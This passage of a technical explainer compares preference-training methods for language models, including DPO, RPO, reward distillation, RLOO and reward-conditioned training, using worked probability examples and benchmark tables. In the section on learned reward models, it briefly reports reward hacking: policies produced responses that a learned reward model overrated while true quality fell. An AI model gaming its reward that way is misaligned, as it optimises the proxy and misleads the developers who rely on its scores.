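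Once the margin matches the target, the ratio between the two responses' probabilities has changed by a factor of exp(η · gap/β). For a given gap, this factor depends only on η/β. In the KL version, η also determines which gaps count as large. If every target is multiplied by ten, most pairs behave much as they do under DPO.

RPO doesn't add missing comparisons. If the only scored pair is the 9 and the 8, the 8 still ends up slightly less likely than the 3 and the 1.

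### What happened in Nemotron-4

According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, NVIDIA replaced DPO partly because the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell steadily under it, even when the chosen responses were good. Another reason was that long training tended to improve one benchmark at the expense of another. The table shows how the scores changed with DPO and then with each round of RPO.

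| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO | RPO round 1 | RPO round 2 | RPO round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval (following instructions), % | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), % | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (programming), % | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
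| MMLU (general knowledge), % | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |

The first round of RPO improved every score, and IFEval rose by 16.5 points. But RPO also used nearly twice as many pairs as DPO, a looser filter on the chosen responses and a much smaller weight on imitating them. NVIDIA did not run DPO for another round on the same 300,000 pairs, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from training on the reward gap.

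This procedure also could not have restored good responses that DPO had already made improbable, because RPO fits changes relative to the reference policy, and the first round's reference was the DPO-trained model. Each later round used the previous round's model as its reference, so the gaps compound. In the four-response example with β at 1, three rounds that fit every gap exactly would give the response scored 8 a probability of 0.047 instead of 0.269, which matches the reward optimum for a β of one third.

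### Scoring pairs that nobody compared

Because a reward model can score any two responses, training is no longer limited to the pairs the raters saw. Fisch and colleagues build on this in reward-model distillation, whose loss is the squared difference between the margin and the reward gap. They prove that if the training pairs cover all possible responses, the policy that minimises this loss is the reward optimum. The proof doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model, and the reward model can be much larger than the policy.

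For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the rejected response's probability relative to the chosen one has fallen to exp(−gap/β) of its original value, not to zero. A rejected response whose reward is 1 lower than the chosen one's therefore keeps a much larger fraction of its original relative probability than one whose reward is 8 lower.

A reward model can be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues also train against several at once. On each batch, the policy may match whichever reward model it fits best. A second term penalises KL(π₀ ‖ π), the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the RLHF penalty. This term grows without limit if the policy stops producing a response that the reference policy produces, so it protects every such response, good or bad.

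To test these methods, they trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of summaries, relabelled the data with it and used it as the final judge. They drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The oracle somewhat favours long summaries. When the training data favoured short summaries or neither length, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and the version with five reward models generally did best. When the data strongly favoured long summaries, distillation from one reward model did best.

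The single reward model learned from the same pairs as DPO, so its advantage did not come from extra information. It may have come from the finite targets or from how the reward model generalises, but the experiment doesn't show which.

Distillation gained little over DPO on ordinary preference data about helpfulness. Distillation from one reward model won 65.6% of comparisons against the starting model, and DPO won 64.2%. When the two were compared directly, each won 48.2% and the rest were ties. The version with five reward models beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%.

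*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) gives each response its own target instead of using pairs. The target is the optimal change in the response's log-probability, r/β − log Z(x). In the four-response example, the target for the 8 is −0.11, which corresponds to a probability of 0.269. Scoring only the 9 and the 8 is then enough to give both the correct probability, leaving 0.001 for the 3 and the 1 combined. With only two scored responses, RPO left the 8 less probable than the 3.

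Z(x) is hard to estimate because rare responses with high rewards can dominate the sum. The method avoids estimating it by replacing each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original rewards, so Z(x) is always β(exp(1/β) − 1). A quantile is close to a win rate against the reference policy, so a response preferred to most of that policy's responses gets a high target even if a better one exists.

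### Combining labels with scores

RPO and distillation rely entirely on the scores. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, keep the preference label and add the score gap g to it. They obtain their first loss, RDPO, by adding a scaled score to the reward in the RLHF objective and repeating the derivation of DPO:

−log σ(m − (β/β₁) · g)

A smaller β₁ puts more trust in the scores. Their second loss, ML-RDPO, treats the label and the score gap as two noisy measurements of the same reward gap, and V is the assumed variance of the second:

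−log σ(m) + (g − m)² / (2V)

The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes on the margin for the pair of responses scored 9 and 8. Positive pushes widen the margin and negative ones narrow it. RDPO uses β₁ = β and ML-RDPO uses V = 1/100, the values from Viano and colleagues' main experiments.

| Loss | Margin 0 | Margin 1 | Margin 4 | Margin 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.018 | 0.00005 |
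| RPO, KL distance | 0.23 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.27 |
| RPO, squared distance | 1 | 0 | −3 | −9 |
| RDPO | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.047 | 0.0001 |
| ML-RDPO | 100.5 | 0.27 | −300 | −900 |

At every margin, RDPO pushes the 8 down, and harder than DPO does. Viano and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a loss of this shape doesn't penalise overshooting. With unlimited votes, the margin does stop growing, but only when it reaches the sum of the reward gap and the scaled score gap, which is 2 for this pair. This has the same effect as halving β, so the 8 ends at 0.119 instead of 0.269. RDPO uses the score gap to push bad rejected responses down further, but does nothing to protect good ones.

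ML-RDPO does spare good rejected responses. Its margin settles at 1.003 for this pair because V is so small that the squared term almost completely outweighs the label. In practice, ML-RDPO is close to reward-model distillation.

Viano and colleagues also test a baseline called MAPPO, which multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by the score gap. A response that lost by a tenth of a point is then pushed down only a tenth as hard, but its implicit reward still has no finite target.

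### What the theorems gain and assume

Viano and colleagues bound how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, measured by average reward minus the KL penalty. For RDPO the bound is of order

√(C · min(E₁, E₂))

C is large if the data rarely contain responses that a policy might write. E₁ is the error from learning with labels alone, which shrinks as the number of comparisons grows but contains a factor of e^(4R), where R is the largest possible reward. E₂ is the average squared error of the score gaps. RDPO therefore does about as well as the better of its two sources, the labels and the score gaps, if β₁ is set correctly.

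The exponential factor arises because votes carry little information about the size of large reward gaps, whereas an accurate score measures it directly. When the scores are precise, the corresponding bound for ML-RDPO grows only with R² + V.

Both theorems assume that the two responses in each pair come independently from one source, that the policy can represent the optimum for any bounded reward, and that training considers only policies with bounded margins. RDPO's theorem also sets β₁ from the ratio of E₂ to E₁, and nobody knows either number in practice. The theorem holds for any kind of error in the scores, so a bias towards long answers only makes E₂ larger.

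ML-RDPO's theorem makes stronger assumptions. It assumes that the score gap is normally distributed around the true reward gap, which rules out a consistent bias. It also assumes that, for a given pair, the label and the score are independent. The binarised version of UltraFeedback violates this second assumption because the highest-scoring response automatically becomes the chosen one, so the label is determined by the scores and isn't a second measurement.

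### Results with UltraFeedback's scores

Viano and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on that dataset. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with GPT-4's on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. RDPO came first in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark and was never worse than third. ML-RDPO came first in two and RPO in one.

They also deliberately swapped the scores of the chosen and rejected responses in up to 30% of pairs. RDPO's performance barely dropped with β₁ at 1/10, but it fell quickly with β₁ at 1/40. ML-RDPO still beat DPO on Mistral-7B when only half the pairs had scores.

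DPO's settings (a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶) probably did not suit Zephyr-7B, because RDPO made the model worse when it was tuned to be close to DPO. RDPO approaches DPO as β₁ grows, and with β₁ at 1 it subtracts only a tenth of the score gap. At that setting, RDPO scored 11.7% on AlpacaEval, below the 15.1% the model scored before any preference training. With β₁ at 1/10, RDPO scored 23.4%.

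The comparison with distillation has a similar weakness. ML-RDPO at V = 1/100 uses almost the same loss as distillation but performed better. Viano and colleagues trained distillation at a tenth of the learning rate, which they say it needed for good results. The lower learning rate may explain more of the difference in performance than the label does.

They also write RPO's KL divergence in the opposite direction from Nemotron-4's. This reduces the gradient that pulls a margin of 10 back toward a target of 1 from 0.27 to about 0.0004. If they trained RPO with the loss as printed, their version barely corrected margins far above the target.

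### From stored pairs to the model's own samples

Sun and colleagues extend RPO from two responses to K by applying one softmax to the implicit rewards and another to the scaled scores, which gives each response two shares. They then minimise the KL divergence between the two sets of shares. Training pushes each response up or down by the difference between its two shares. The squared distance also has a version for K responses, which compares each response with the average of the others.

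In online training, the policy writes the K responses afresh at every step and a judge scores them. Sun and colleagues show that online RPO with the squared distance is equivalent to an established reinforcement learning method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). RLOO raises or lowers each response according to its advantage, which is its score minus the average score of the other samples. If the policy happens to write each of the four example responses once, the advantages are:

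- reward 9: 9 − 4 = 5
- reward 8: 8 − 4.33 = 3.67
- reward 3: 3 − 6 = −3
- reward 1: 1 − 6.67 = −5.67

The second-best response goes up, whereas UltraFeedback's pairing rule never marks it as chosen.

The 8 has a positive advantage only early in training. On average, a response's advantage is its reward minus the policy's average reward. The reference policy averages 5.9, so the 8 starts with an advantage of 2.1. As the policy learns to avoid the 3 and the 1, its average rises above 8 and the advantage of the 8 turns negative. At the reward optimum, the average is 8.72 and the advantage is −0.72. If only rewards counted, training would keep lowering the probability of the 8 until the policy produced only the 9.

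The KL penalty prevents that. RLOO subtracts β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] from each score before it computes the advantages, so a response loses points if its probability has risen and gains points if its probability has fallen. With β at 1, the response scored 9 has an adjusted score of 9 − 0.89 = 8.11 at the reward optimum, and the response scored 8 has 8 + 0.11 = 8.11. The 3 and the 1 also adjust to 8.11. All advantages are then zero in every batch, and the probability of the response scored 8 stays at 0.269.

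Even before that point, RLOO penalises a response only slightly if it is only slightly worse than the others. If a batch late in training contains three responses with reward 9 and one with reward 8, the last has an advantage of −1 before the KL adjustment. A response with reward 1 in its place would have an advantage of −8. RLOO also updates on a response only when the policy generates it, whereas DPO pushes down the rejected response in a stored pair on every pass through the data, however rare that response has become. The drawback of RLOO is that a response that has become very rare seldom has a chance to recover.

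Some popular variants weaken this protection. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the scores in the group. The lowest-scoring response therefore gets an advantage of −1.73 whether the scores are three 9s and one 8 or three 9s and one 1. When all the other responses in a group score equally, GRPO, like DPO, does not account for how much worse the remaining one is.

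Sun and colleagues liken the softmax in RPO to GRPO's normalisation, but the softmax keeps part of the difference between the 8 and the 1. With η at 1 and a policy that still equals the reference policy, the push is −0.14 for the 8 and −0.25 for the 1. In the first example, the softmax raises the 8 less than RLOO does. With one sample of each response, the 8's share of the scores is 0.268 and its share of the implicit rewards is 0.25, so the 8 hardly rises.

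Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) use a related loss in *Direct Nash Optimization*. Its target depends on a response's expected win rate against the model's own responses, so the preferences don't have to be consistent with any set of rewards. In practice they train only on pairs with a large difference in quality, which leaves out rejected responses that are only slightly worse than the chosen ones.

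### A test in which the true judge is known

Most comparisons of preference methods train on one judge's preferences and evaluate with another's. Sun and colleagues instead treated NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B reward model as the true judge in both training and evaluation. Because its scores defined quality, the reward gaps contained no error.

They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 100,000 written answers. Each fine-tuned model then wrote several responses to 120,000 prompts from real users. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and another picked at random became the rejected one. The table gives win rates against the fine-tuned starting model on 1,024 new prompts.

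| Method | Scores in training | 8B | 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | none, only labels from the true judge | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Offline RPO, KL, 2 responses | true judge | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Offline RPO, KL, 4 responses | true judge | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Offline RPO, squared, 2 responses | true judge | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| Offline RPO, squared, 4 responses | true judge | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| Online RPO, KL | true judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
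| Online RPO, squared (RLOO) | true judge | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Online RPO, KL | learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| Online RPO, squared (RLOO) | learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.6% |

In offline training, using the exact reward gap did not improve on tuned DPO. The 8B results for DPO and for RPO with the KL distance are within each other's margins of error. On the separate AlpacaEval prompts, RPO scored slightly higher than DPO with the 8B model (72.8% against 71.6%) and slightly lower with the 70B model (80.9% against 82.2%). RPO with the squared distance, which enforces the gap most strictly, did clearly worse than DPO at both sizes. The 70B figures come from single runs.

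Using four responses instead of two also made no consistent difference. In theory it should help, because it adds comparisons in which a good response can be the preferred one.

There are reasons to expect such a result even if DPO unlearns good responses. Sun and colleagues saved the model every 50 steps and kept the version with the best validation score, which stops DPO before its margins grow too large. They also tuned η between 1 and 100. The average score rose only from 5.28 to 5.50 under DPO, so reward gaps of a few tenths were probably common. At an η of 100, a gap of 0.2 becomes a target of 20, which makes RPO effectively the same as DPO. A model can also get a high average score without producing the second-best response, as in the four-response example.

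Switching to online training helped more than using the size of the reward gap. The online KL version of RPO scored higher than its offline counterpart with four responses, by 8.4 points with the 8B model and 8.6 with the 70B model. It was also more stable than RLOO, which crashed in several runs. Its score rose faster than RLOO's, while its KL divergence from the reference policy grew more slowly.

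Repeated offline training gave a similar benefit. After each round, Sun and colleagues sampled new responses from the latest model and used that model as the new reference policy. Over three rounds of plain DPO, the 8B model's score rose from 68.0% to 76.1% and then 83.0%, which was higher than after a single round of online RPO. The 70B model reached 90.3% after three rounds of offline RPO and 90.1% after three rounds of online RPO. Fresh responses seem to matter more than the size of the gap, although the later rounds also used new prompts.

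### When the scores come from a learned reward model

The online results depend on access to the true judge. If the judges were people, developers would need a learned reward model instead, so Sun and colleagues also trained reward models on the same pairs that DPO used. Online RPO with the learned reward model reached 57.3% with the 8B model, far below DPO's 70.5%, and barely improved the 70B model.

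The cause was reward hacking: the policy produced responses that the learned reward model overrated. As training went on, the learned model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell. Errors in the learned model can also remove good responses. If it gives a short, correct answer a score of 3 when the answer deserves 8, online training will lower that answer's probability as efficiently as it lowers the probability of bad answers, and the finite target will be wrong.

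Fisch and colleagues also learned their reward models from the preference data, but distillation did at least as well as DPO. They trained offline, so the reward model only had to score responses similar to those it had learned from. Online training keeps moving to new responses, where the reward model makes larger errors that the data does not correct. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend online RPO only with a strong reward model or a program that checks answers. For human labels, they recommend repeated offline rounds, each with new comparisons.

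NVIDIA followed the first recommendation when training *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a family of reasoning models. Two rounds of online RPO against a separately trained 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the 49-billion-parameter model's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 69.1 to 88.1. The smallest model went through two rounds of offline RPO on its own responses. NVIDIA reports no matching DPO run for either model.

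### Why the two sets of experiments disagree

Viano and colleagues found that training on the size of the score gap helps in offline training, but Sun and colleagues found that it doesn't. Sun and colleagues had perfect scores, while Viano and colleagues trained on scores from GPT-4 and evaluated with Claude. Errors in the scores therefore can't explain the disagreement, since they would favour the opposite result.

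In the study by Sun and colleagues, the model under training wrote both responses in each pair, whereas UltraFeedback's responses came from a variety of other models. Those responses probably varied more in quality, which would mean the size of the gap added more information to the preference label. The experiments of Yan and colleagues on mathematics problems also suggest that DPO suppresses rejected responses faster when the model under training did not write them, so a finite target would have more damage to prevent. Running tuned versions of DPO and RPO on both kinds of data would test this explanation.

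Tuning is the other obvious difference. Viano and colleagues tried five values each of β₁ and V on Zephyr-7B and chose between them using AlpacaEval, but left DPO at its usual settings. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas, 2026) shows how risky that is. It reports training models of several sizes from one family over a dense grid of settings. The best learning rate changed with model size, and the best settings for one dataset did not carry over to another. Low validation loss was only weakly related to good benchmark results.

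A larger comparison also favours tuned DPO, though not decisively. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 DPO variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs of each. None was significantly better than plain DPO, which averaged 49.8%. But because results varied widely between runs and the significance test was strict, a variant would have had to beat plain DPO by about six points to pass.

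Tuning may not explain the whole benefit of scores, because the benefit was larger when Viano and colleagues retuned the baselines for three small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. RPO and RIPO, a squared-distance relative of RDPO, did best on the smallest model, and RDPO did best on the largest. RDPO's success is still poor evidence for lowering the probability of good rejected responses less, since its loss lowers it more than DPO's does. A useful control would be DPO with β halved, which has the same optimum as RDPO at its main setting if the scores are accurate and votes are unlimited.

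## Training one model on responses of every reward level

RPO and related methods change the DPO loss to use scores. Zhang and colleagues keep the loss and put the score in the prompt instead. They train a reward-conditioned policy, which learns to write responses of whatever reward level the prompt specifies. A good rejected response then becomes a correct response to a prompt that specifies its score, so training no longer only lowers its probability. When people use the model, the prompt always specifies the highest score.

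### Turning one comparison into two

Write g for the requested score, or goal, and r(x, y) for the judge's score of a response. Zhang and colleagues define a goal reward:

R(x, y, g) = −(g − r(x, y))²

The goal reward is zero if the response has exactly the score specified in the prompt and falls as its score moves away in either direction, so a response can lose points for being too good. Suppose a stored pair contains a preferred response scored 9 and a rejected one scored 8. If the prompt specifies a 9, their goal rewards are 0 and −1, and the first response is still preferred. If it specifies an 8, the rewards are −1 and 0, and the preference reverses. Each stored pair therefore becomes two training pairs with opposite winners. DPO, or any other method that trains on pairs, can use the doubled dataset.

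The DPO loss uses only which response won, not the squared distance. The first version of the paper (2024) used a goal reward of 1 for a matching score and 0 otherwise, which produces the same pairs.

With a single label per request, the margin can still grow without limit. The table shows the end result of training in the worked example, which has only two possible responses.

| Policy at the limit of training | Reward 9 | Reward 8 |
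| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 1 | 0 |
| Relabelled pairs, asked for a 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Relabelled pairs, asked for an 8 | 0 | 1 |

The 8 survives, but only when the prompt asks for an 8.

In the other worked example, responses with rewards of 9 and 1 each beat a response with a reward of 0, so ordinary DPO has no reason to favour the 9 over the 1. Zhang and colleagues give the reward-conditioned policy a probability of 1 of producing the 9 when the prompt asks for a reward of 9. The goal reward favours that answer, since it gives the 1 a value of −64, but the relabelled pairs don't guarantee that the policy will produce it. The only pair with a request for a 9 compares the 9 with the 0, so the loss under that request doesn't include the 1. The model has to generalise from other requests and prompts to learn that the 1 is a bad answer here.

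### Earlier models that take a score as input

Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA had already trained a model on both good and bad responses by labelling each with its quality. The method of Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, has four steps:

1. A model learns from human ratings to predict attributes such as quality, humour and toxicity, each on a scale from 0 to 9.
2. That model labels the responses in large collections of conversations.
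3. A second model learns by imitation to write each response, given the prompt and the response's labels.
4. The second model writes new responses under requests for top quality. The first model labels them, and the second model trains on them with the labels they actually earned.

Imitation training has no rejected responses. It raises the probability of each response given that response's labels, and never directly lowers the probability of a good one. With GPT-4 grading the answers to 80 questions, the 43-billion-parameter SteerLM scored a total of 655.75 points and ChatGPT-3.5 scored 629.25.

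*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the imitation loss does not measure whether the model's responses have the requested attributes. It also describes a second version of SteerLM, which samples several responses and adds a KL loss to bring the output closer to the request. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a reimplementation of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model, though its training differed from the original's in several ways.

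A request can also be impossible to satisfy. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, give the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* that is extremely helpful and extremely short, and warn that SteerLM may respond unpredictably to such requests. In their own method, directional preference alignment, the prompt specifies a direction instead of a level. It might give helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and verbosity a weight of −0.6, and the model then tries to maximise the weighted sum.

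Wang and colleagues had the model write 16 responses for each prompt and direction, then fine-tuned it on the one with the highest weighted score. Their model beat SteerLM on AlpacaEval 2 and was competitive with DPO. This method doesn't train the model to make the second-best response less likely either, but it discards that response, so the model learns nothing from it.

Zhang and colleagues combine a requested score with DPO's contrast between two responses. Their method therefore lowers the probability of one of the two responses, and the requested score determines which one. Like SteerLM, it has difficulty with unusual requests, such as a request for a score of 10, because such scores are rare in the training data.

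### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best policy as the amount of data grows. They measure a policy by the average goal reward it earns when the prompt requests the top score. With N relabelled pairs, the method's shortfall from the best policy is at most a constant times 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of pairs halves the bound.

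The theorem covers a version of the method with an added imitation term. It assumes that the true goal reward is bounded and belongs to a known class of functions, and that preferences under each request follow the Bradley–Terry model. The relabelled pairs don't fit that last assumption. When the request is for a 9 and the two responses score 9 and 8, their goal rewards differ by 1, so under Bradley–Terry the 9 would win 73% of the time, but in the relabelled data it always wins.

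The theorem also assumes that the data covers requests for a 10 well enough that any reward function badly wrong about them is noticeably wrong on the stored pairs too. If few stored responses scored 10, this holds only when what a 10 looks like can be inferred from lower-scoring responses. The theorem therefore assumes much of the generalisation that the method needs.

The constant in the bound contains the factor (1 + eᴮ)², where B is the width of the range of goal rewards. On a scale from 1 to 10, goal rewards run from −81 to 0, which makes the factor about 10⁷⁰. No real dataset is large enough to make the bound informative with a factor of that size. The theorem also doesn't address unlearning, since a policy can do well on this measure while never writing a response with a reward of 8.

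### Benchmark results

For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained five models on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's scores as the requested scores. They used the same settings for DPO and the relabelled version, including a β of 0.01. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the average score on six academic tests of subjects such as mathematics, science and reasoning. SPPO is a version of Gemma-2-9B that had already had preference training on UltraFeedback.

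| Model | AlpacaEval: before | DPO | Relabelled | Academic: before | DPO | Relabelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 19.65 | 18.76 | 25.99 | 49.21 | 50.34 | 50.05 |
| Qwen2-7B | 20.93 | 21.46 | 31.17 | 53.65 | 53.74 | 54.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.79 | 28.67 | 31.20 | 51.78 | 53.50 | 54.37 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 49.20 | 50.70 | 59.27 | 58.02 | 59.22 | 59.75 |
| SPPO | 55.60 | 52.75 | 60.97 | 57.77 | 58.77 | 59.55 |

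On AlpacaEval, relabelling beat DPO by 2.5 to 9.7 points. On the academic tests, it scored less than one point above DPO for four models and 0.3 points below for Mistral. Llama's academic gain comes entirely from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, where its score rose from 56.6 to 63.3. On the other five tests, Llama averaged 0.3 points lower with relabelling than with DPO.

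On Arena-Hard, much of the advantage of relabelling came from avoiding the drop that DPO caused. DPO lowered Gemma's score from 42.8 to 35.8, while training on the relabelled data raised it only slightly, to 43.9. Qwen2 gained more from relabelling, rising from 24.3 to 30.1, while DPO lowered its score to 21.9.

Zhang and colleagues ran most of their further tests on Qwen2-7B.

| Version of Qwen2-7B | Length-adjusted win rate |
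| --- | --- |
| Before training | 20.93 |
| DPO | 21.46 |
| DPO, asked for a 10 | 24.44 |
| Relabelled data, asked for a 10 | 31.17 |
| Relabelled data, asked for an 8 | 28.66 |
| Relabelled data, asked for a 6 | 25.56 |
| Half the data, relabelled | 29.56 |
| Relabelled with DPO's own implicit reward | 32.61 |
| Relabelled, without requests for high rejected scores | 29.36 |
| Relabelled, without requests for low rejected scores | 31.81 |

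Relabelling half the data gives as many pairs as the original dataset, but from half as many prompts. Qwen2 kept most of its gain, so doubling the number of pairs can't explain the gain. The same test is less convincing for Gemma, which scored 53.12, or 2.4 points above DPO, compared with 8.6 points above for the full relabelled dataset.

The requested score affects quality, but less than one might expect from the scores themselves. When asked for a 6 out of 10, the relabelled model had a higher length-adjusted win rate than the DPO model did when asked for a 10. Without the length adjustment, its win rate was slightly lower (18.88 against 20.75).

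Zhang and colleagues also report beating RPO, but their version of RPO left both models worse than before training, with Qwen2 falling to 20.29 and Gemma to 43.14. Poorly chosen settings could explain those drops, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether using a score in the prompt works better than using it in the loss.

### What a request for a 10 preserves

Users ask the model for a 10, but the relabelled pair of a 9 and an 8 doesn't include that request. The effect on the 8's probability therefore depends on how the model generalises from one requested score to another. If it didn't generalise at all, its probabilities when asked for a 10 would be the same as the reference policy's, and training would have achieved nothing.

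The goal reward suggests one way the model might generalise. Under a request for g, the goal rewards of the two responses differ by

(r(w) − r(l)) · (2g − r(w) − r(l))

For the responses with rewards of 9 and 8, this margin is 2g − 17, which equals −1 when the model is asked for an 8, 1 for a 9 and 3 for a 10. A model that followed this formula would therefore separate the two responses three times as strongly when asked for a 10 as for a 9. The next table applies these margins to the four-response example, with β = 1 and no other pairs in the data.

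| Requested score | Margin of the 9 over the 8 | Reward 9 | Reward 8 | Reward 3 | Reward 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | −1 | 0.169 | 0.459 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.459 | 0.169 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.742 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.110 |

This policy makes the response with reward 8 less likely than either bad response when it is conditioned on a reward of 10. A model that had learned the goal reward of all four responses would avoid the 3 and the 1, but it would still give the 8 a probability of 0.047, compared with 0.269 at the reward optimum. A reward-conditioned policy can therefore be capable of writing the 8 and still rarely write it for an ordinary user.

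Relabelling does offer some protection under every request, because the two new pairs push in opposite directions. Suppose the margin of the 9 over the 8 is a + b under a request for a 9 and a − b under a request for an 8. The combined loss is

−log σ(a + b) − log σ(b − a)

This is lowest when a is zero, whatever the value of b, so training removes any preference between the two responses that doesn't depend on the requested score. If the responses have equal scores, the two requests are identical and the pushes cancel completely. The pushes should nearly cancel for scores such as 8.9 and 8.8 if the model treats the two requests almost alike, whereas ordinary DPO has no such mechanism.

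This cancellation complicates the main evidence on unlearning, in which relabelling nearly prevented the fall in the log-probability of good rejected responses. Zhang and colleagues don't state which score, if any, the prompts requested during that measurement. If each prompt requested the response's own score, the probability would be high because the model was trained to produce that response for that score. If the prompts requested no score, the cancellation alone could have kept the probability steady. Only measuring the probability with prompts that request a 10 would show whether the policy people use is still likely to produce these responses.

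Label smoothing also complicates the same experiment. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.3 for both versions of Qwen2, so even the DPO baseline had a finite target margin of 0.85. With β at 0.01, though, that margin still lets the ratio between two responses' probabilities change by a factor of more than 10³⁶.

In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues argue that learning to write responses with rewards of 8 and 9 teaches the model features that help it write a 10. If so, training preserves the model's knowledge of good answers but not the probability of any particular one. That could be enough for someone who wants the best possible response, and someone who wants variety could vary the reward they ask for. In the two-response example, asking for a 9 in 73% of conversations and an 8 in the rest would produce the two responses in the same ratio as the reward optimum with a β of 1. Zhang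 and colleagues did not test such a mixture.

### Where the gains come from

Relabelling raised Qwen2's win rate by 9.7 points over DPO. Asking for a 10 in the DPO model's prompt raised its win rate by 3.0 points without further training. The original Qwen2 might also improve with that prompt, but Zhang and colleagues give no figure for it.

The most direct test of the unlearning explanation is to remove the training pairs that teach the model to write high-scoring rejected responses on request. If the gain came from preserving those responses, most of it should disappear. The win rate fell by only 1.8 points, from 31.17 to 29.36, still 7.9 points above DPO. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so a difference that small could be due to chance. Removing the low-scoring rejected responses instead raised the win rate by 0.6 points. The direction of these changes fits the explanation of Zhang and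 colleagues, but the effect is small.

Another experiment removed all the reversed pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated five responses to each of 19,800 prompts, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. In one version, the prompt specified the chosen response's score, and the rejected response was never the preferred one. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Reward model that ranked the responses | DPO | Requests for chosen scores only | Full relabelling |
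| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PairRM (0.4 billion parameters) | 41.76 | 44.72 | 48.20 |
| ArmoRM (8 billion parameters) | 42.32 | 48.73 | not reported |

With ArmoRM, the win rate rose by 6.4 points. Training always pushed the probability of the rejected responses down, so this gain cannot come from teaching the model to write them. With the weaker PairRM, the reversed pairs added 3.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to PairRM's errors, arguing that a weak reward model rejects more good responses, so there are more to save from being unlearned. That is plausible for mislabelled pairs, but DPO also unlearns good responses that were correctly rejected for being slightly worse. There were probably few of these, because each pair contained the best and worst of five responses.

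The gain may also come from richer labels. Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's scores with the implicit rewards of a model they had already trained with DPO, and the win rate was slightly higher, at 32.61%. The method therefore doesn't need a judge's scores, but it may still benefit from graded scores, since an implicit reward is more detailed than a single win or loss.

This result also counts against the unlearning explanation. If DPO had greatly lowered the probability of a good response, that response would get a low implicit reward, and the relabelled data would teach the model to write it when asked for a poor answer. The new training run would then repeat DPO's mistake, yet the gain was as large as before.

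More detailed scores seem to help. With ArmoRM, requesting scores for five attributes, including honesty and helpfulness, gave a win rate of 56.57, compared with 48.73 for requesting a single score. SimPO, which does not use requested scores, reached 53.70 on similar data, higher than the single-score version. In a separate comparison that started from a weaker model, DPO scored 11.60 and relabelling 16.66. InfoNCA, which uses explicit rewards in its loss, scored 14.83, achieving most of that gain without a score in the prompt.

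The remaining explanation is style. GPT-4 scored the training responses and a GPT-4 model also judges AlpacaEval, so asking the model for a response that scores 10 amounts to asking for what GPT-4 models rate highly. The weak results on academic tests, which have fixed answers, fit this explanation. For some models, the style includes longer answers. Compared with DPO, relabelling made answers 38% longer for Mistral and 65% longer for SPPO, and the length adjustment may not remove all the benefit of the extra length. But answers from Qwen2 and Llama stayed about the same length, so length doesn't explain their gains.

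Together, the tests suggest that most of the benefit comes from linking scores to features of the text and then asking for the highest score. Avoiding the loss of good rejected responses appears to help less, and mainly when the judge makes many mistakes. Training DPO with a request for a 10 in every prompt would help separate the effect of the scores from that of the added instruction.

### Later work

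No independent group appears to have published a replication of these results. Conditional training is still used. *Steerable by Design* (2026), which studies how to control the concepts in a model's replies, includes a SteerLM-style model among its baselines. *SeRA* develops the other idea, learning from DPO's implicit rewards, by using them to select training pairs and to build new pairs from the updated policy's responses.

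*Reward Alignment Optimization* also gives each response its own target. It uses an explicit reward model to set exact target probabilities, then trains the policy towards them on stored data. The normalising term is again unknown, and the method handles this by relating the terms of prompts that begin with the same text. The prompt doesn't have to request a score, so a good rejected response can keep its probability under the prompt that people actually use.

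## Whether losing good rejected responses harms the trained model

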